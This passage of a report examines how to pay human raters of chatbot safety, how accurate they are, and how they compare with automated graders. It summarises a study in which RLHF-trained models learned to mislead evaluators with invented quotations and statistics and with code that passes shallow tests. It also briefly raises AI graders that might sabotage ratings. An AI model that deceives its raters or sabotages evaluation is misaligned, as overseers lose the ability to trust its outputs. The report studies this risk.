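A majority vote of five such raters does far better if their mistakes are independent. It catches nearly every harmful reply and wrongly flags about 11 safe ones, so about 90% of its "harmful" labels are correct. That takes 50,000 labels. A cheaper plan has one rater read everything and asks four more people only about the replies that the first one flagged:

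| Plan | Labels bought | Harmful replies caught | Safe replies flagged | "Harmful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater | 10,000 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| Majority of five on every reply | 50,000 | 100 | 11 | 90% |
| One rater, then four more on flagged replies | 12,360 | 95 | 7 | 93% |

The cheaper plan misses the five harmful replies that the first rater passed, because nobody checks them again. An employer that worries more about missing harmful replies than about wasted effort should tell the first rater to flag anything doubtful.

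Majority voting is less accurate here too when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose 4% of the safe replies look alarming, such as a poison-safety leaflet that lists lethal doses. Each rater flags 80% of these as harmful, but only 1.9% of the other safe replies. Each rater is still right on 95% of safe replies, yet a majority vote of five raters now flags 374 safe replies, and only 21% of the replies it labels "harmful" are harmful.

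False alarms also distort the headline result of a safety test. A single 95% accurate rater would report a harm rate of 5.9% when the truth is 1%. If a new version of the chatbot halved the true rate, the reported rate would fall only to 5.45%, and a developer could easily overlook the improvement. The usual correction subtracts the false-alarm rate and rescales the rest:

(5.9% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 1%.

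The correction works only if the employer knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If raters flag 5.5% of safe replies but the employer assumes 5%, the corrected harm rate is 1.55%. Measuring a 5% false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 labels on safe gold questions. A gold set that is half harmful wouldn't reliably reveal the problem, because 95% of the same raters' "harmful" labels on it would be correct.

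### The few direct tests of pay

Almost nobody has tested whether incentives improve safety labels, and no published experiment appears to have compared different payments for labels of harm. Liu and colleagues tested gold questions on safety preferences but offered every rater the same bonus. One experiment comes close, because it compared raters with and without a bonus as they checked whether a chatbot's statements were true, which its designers treat as a safety problem.

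Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people on Prolific to fact-check sentences from replies by Google's Gemini. Raters could search the web. The researchers compared their labels with reference answers from high-quality human raters on 280 difficult sentences, those on which an AI fact-checker had the lowest confidence. Raters on ordinary hourly pay were right 67.3% of the time. A separate group, offered double hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, was right 68.9% of the time.

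That difference could be due to chance. By a rough calculation from the reported error, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 8, so it doesn't show that bonuses are useless. On the sentences that the AI fact-checker got wrong, which were also harder for people, the bonus group scored 67.1%, compared with 61.4% for the comparison group. This gain was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons.

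The pass mark may have weakened the incentive. To earn the bonus, raters needed 80% accuracy on at least six sentences, and they typically judged about 14 an hour. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a 16% chance of getting at least 12 out of 14, but a 42% chance of getting at least five out of six. The rule therefore rewarded judging fewer sentences as well as judging them more accurately, and raters offered the bonus slowed down.

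Practice seems to have helped more than the bonus. When the researchers later returned to the same pool, many raters had done more fact-checking, and accuracy on those 280 sentences was 74.1% without any bonus. That was a gain of nearly seven points, about four times the 1.6-point gain from the bonus. However, the researchers did not assign the practice at random, and better raters may have been more likely to stay.

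Two other experiments are further from safety labelling:

- Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told half of 192 participants about a possible £6 bonus before they answered questions on law, medicine and an invented language with a chatbot's help. Knowing about it made no significant difference. But the bonus depended on whether another AI improved by copying a participant's way of questioning the chatbot, and nobody earned it.
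- *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies in which people answered mathematics questions, alone or with a chatbot. The pilot that paid a small bonus per correct answer had higher average accuracy in 19 of 27 comparisons. The researchers worried that the bonus might also tempt people to look up the answers.

### Convincing wrong answers

Even raters with a strong incentive to be right can accept a wrong answer if it is argued well. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judged a small model's answers before and after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually means training a chatbot with a reward model.

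In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct, with the model arguing for one of them. They earned $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. In the other task, ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to test a program. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one.

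| Task, and what the model learned to please | Wrong judgments before | Wrong judgments after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, a reward model built on judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, a reward model built on Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, the two simplest tests of each program | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

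The raters worked as hard as before. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. The model had learned to invent plausible quotations and statistics and to write tangled programs that passed the simple tests people tend to try.

The students' pay scheme was a poor way to measure their confidence. A student who thought a program equally likely to be right or wrong would earn $5 on average by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by saying they were unsure. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme was not a proper scoring rule and warned readers not to treat the answers as probabilities. Every student was paid this way, so the experiment can't show how much worse unpaid raters would have done.

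Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later argued, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that much of the effect of training in this experiment came from serious bugs. The training program cut the texts so short that the model usually couldn't have found the right answer, so it could learn little except how to sound convincing. When they fixed this in one of the experiments and used a newer model, training made the answers more accurate. The original team replied that such limits are common in practice.

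This dispute is about whether ordinary training teaches models to mislead. In the tests on people, paid raters accepted far more wrong answers when the answers were better argued. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat those tests, and their criticism doesn't change that result.

Jain and colleagues found something similar with a newer system. Some of their raters saw the AI fact-checker's reasoning and verdict beside each of the 280 difficult sentences. Accuracy rose from 71% to 86% when the verdict was right, but the published averages imply that it fell from about 61% to about 45% when the verdict was wrong. The two effects nearly cancelled out. Offering raters a bonus for accuracy did not reduce their trust in wrong verdicts.

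Showing raters only the search results and quotations that the fact-checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict, worked better. Accuracy rose from 67.3% to 73.3%, and raters did no worse when the AI was wrong. Once raters had more practice, even this help made no difference, and seeing the reasoning, verdict and stated confidence together lowered their accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%.

People who check an answer themselves can still misjudge it. In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning the chatbot, but the chatbot alone was right on 75% of the questions. In a second study, people who researched long answers from GPT-4 online became more confident in them, even in the wrong ones. Both studies used older models, and current chatbots argue more fluently.

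### When the rater lacks time or knowledge

A bonus only helps if raters are able to put in more effort. Wen's readers had three minutes for a text of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. They already used all of that time, so a bigger bonus would have done little. In DICES, the median rater spent two minutes on a conversation and its questions. That leaves less than eight seconds for each of the 16 safety questions, even if reading took no time.

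Offering a bonus doesn't help when raters lack the knowledge to judge an output. Someone who has never worked in a laboratory can't tell whether a reply about culturing a dangerous bacterium leaves out the essential step, and few raters could find a subtle flaw in a legal argument or a long computer program.

An employer can test whether its raters lack time or expertise by extending the small pilot that Ho and colleagues recommend. It can give the same fifty replies to ordinary raters under the usual time limit, ordinary raters with an hour each, and specialists. If only the specialists do well, the money should go to them. If an hour is enough for ordinary raters, the employer can keep the short limit for a first reading and pay for longer readings of the replies flagged in it.

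### How labels differ between groups

The DICES raters came from different age groups and were Asian, Black, Latine, multiracial or white. A second part of the dataset has 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 labels per conversation, and 173 raters from India and the United States. Aroyo and colleagues found that some groups agreed among themselves more than others did, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latine raters agreed most by one standard statistic, while white raters agreed most by the share who chose the most popular answer. After the exclusions, each ethnic group had only 13 to 25 people, so a few unusual raters could affect the result. The paper gives no simple figure for how much more often one group says "unsafe" than another.

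*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports on HUMAINE, a much larger project that mostly measured general preferences. Prolific compared 28 chatbots using 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics. Each person talked to two unnamed chatbots at once, then chose the better one on five criteria, including "Trust, Ethics & Safety".

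People's rankings of chatbots differed most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model by the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it fell from second to tenth. These shifts exaggerate the differences in preference, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, and a tiny change in preference can move such a model several places.

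On trust and safety, 65% of the comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when people chose an overall winner. Ordinary conversations probably give chatbots few chances to be unsafe, so people see no difference between them. A developer therefore learns little about safety by asking the public which chatbot it prefers, and has to show raters the difficult replies, as DICES did.

Petrova and colleagues also cite work by Kirk and colleagues (2024), who built the PRISM dataset, as evidence that preference data for safety training should come from a varied group of people. Prolific sells access to such groups, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

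### Paying people without silencing a minority

Suppose 30% of people sincerely find a joke about religion harmful, and an employer pays raters a bonus for matching the majority of five other raters. A rater who finds the joke harmful would earn the bonus 16% of the time by saying so and 84% of the time by entering "safe". Raters who learn this have a reason to hide their opinion. Paying for agreement with an expert gives the same reason to anyone who can guess the expert's view and doesn't share it. Dismissing raters who often disagree has the same effect, even without a bonus.

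Employers could instead compare raters only with others in their own group. Suppose a fifth of the raters are devout and 70% of them find a joke harmful, while 20% of everyone else does. A devout rater who honestly enters "harmful" would match the majority label from five other devout raters 84% of the time. The scheme is still unfair to a devout rater who likes the joke. The employer must also ask about religion, and raters have a reason to lie about it if one group is easier to match.

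A better method is to pay raters a flat rate for their own opinion and a bonus for predicting how others will answer. The flat rate gives them no financial reason to change their opinion. The devout rater can enter "harmful", predict that 30% of raters will agree, and earn the full bonus. Under the quadratic rule, the best prediction is the share the rater really expects, and predicting well requires reading the joke. With only five raters, the observed share will often be 20% or 40% when the true share is 30%, but these errors average out over many items.

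The employer must keep the spread of answers. If the record shows that 30% of all raters and 70% of devout raters found a joke harmful, a developer can decide later whether to block it everywhere, only in some products or not at all. The single label "safe" would not leave the developer that choice. DICES keeps every rater's answers for this reason. It also excluded people who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label, which catches carelessness without penalizing unpopular opinions.

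The main expense is paying for more raters. Measuring a share near 30% to within nine percentage points takes about 100 people instead of the usual three to five, and doing this separately for five groups takes about 500. An employer could afford large panels for a few hundred disputed items and use small ones for matters of fact.

### People and automated graders

An automated grader can already check facts more accurately than a typical rater. Jain and colleagues tested their AI fact-checker on all 1,918 sentences in their collection. It searched the web, produced 50 verdicts on each sentence and took the most common one. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for their majority vote. Raters with more practice later reached 82.7% individually, closing more than half of the gap between individual raters and the AI. The AI dates from 2025, and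 graders built on newer models would probably do better.

Human raters were still more accurate than the AI where its verdicts were inconsistent. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the AI's usable verdicts agreed, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using human labels for those sentences and the AI's for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, which rose to 91.3% when the raters could also see the AI's search results and quotations. With this approach, the employer needs human labels on only about 15% of the sentences.

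This arrangement leaves a safety gap because people don't check the verdicts the AI is more confident about. The figures imply that the AI made about 236 mistakes, and 125 of them were among those unchecked verdicts. Raters would have seen only the other 111. An employer should therefore also send people a random sample of the confident verdicts to learn how often the AI is confident but wrong.

Developers usually judge an automated grader by how well it agrees with human labels. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that these labels may be a poor standard, because projects define their criteria differently or not at all, and raters interpret vague instructions in their own ways. In one popular test of text summaries, people scored fluency from 1 to 5 by comparing several summaries. Later studies asked AI graders to score from 1 to 3 or from 1 to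 100, sometimes with a different definition of fluency, but still treated agreement with the original scores as proof that the grader worked. The term "harmful" is at least as open to interpretation as "fluency".

Inaccurate human labels also make a good grader look worse than it is. If a grader is 99% accurate and the human labels are 95% accurate, with independent mistakes, the two agree 94% of the time. In about five out of six disagreements, the human label is wrong. A developer that retrained the grader to match the labels would teach it the raters' errors. Experts need to settle the disagreements before anyone counts them against the grader.

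Human labels remain the reference standard for questions of value. Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than an AI about human preferences, and that an AI will struggle to predict what people want in completely new situations without asking them. An AI grader may accurately predict that 30% of people will dislike a joke, but someone has to ask people from time to time to check whether that is still true.

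They also argue that developers should not fully trust AI graders that might one day sabotage the rating process. This is a reason to keep some human checks on questions of fact even after AI graders become more accurate than people. Experts with enough time and their own sources have to do these checks, because a rater who spends two minutes on a reply will mostly add false alarms.
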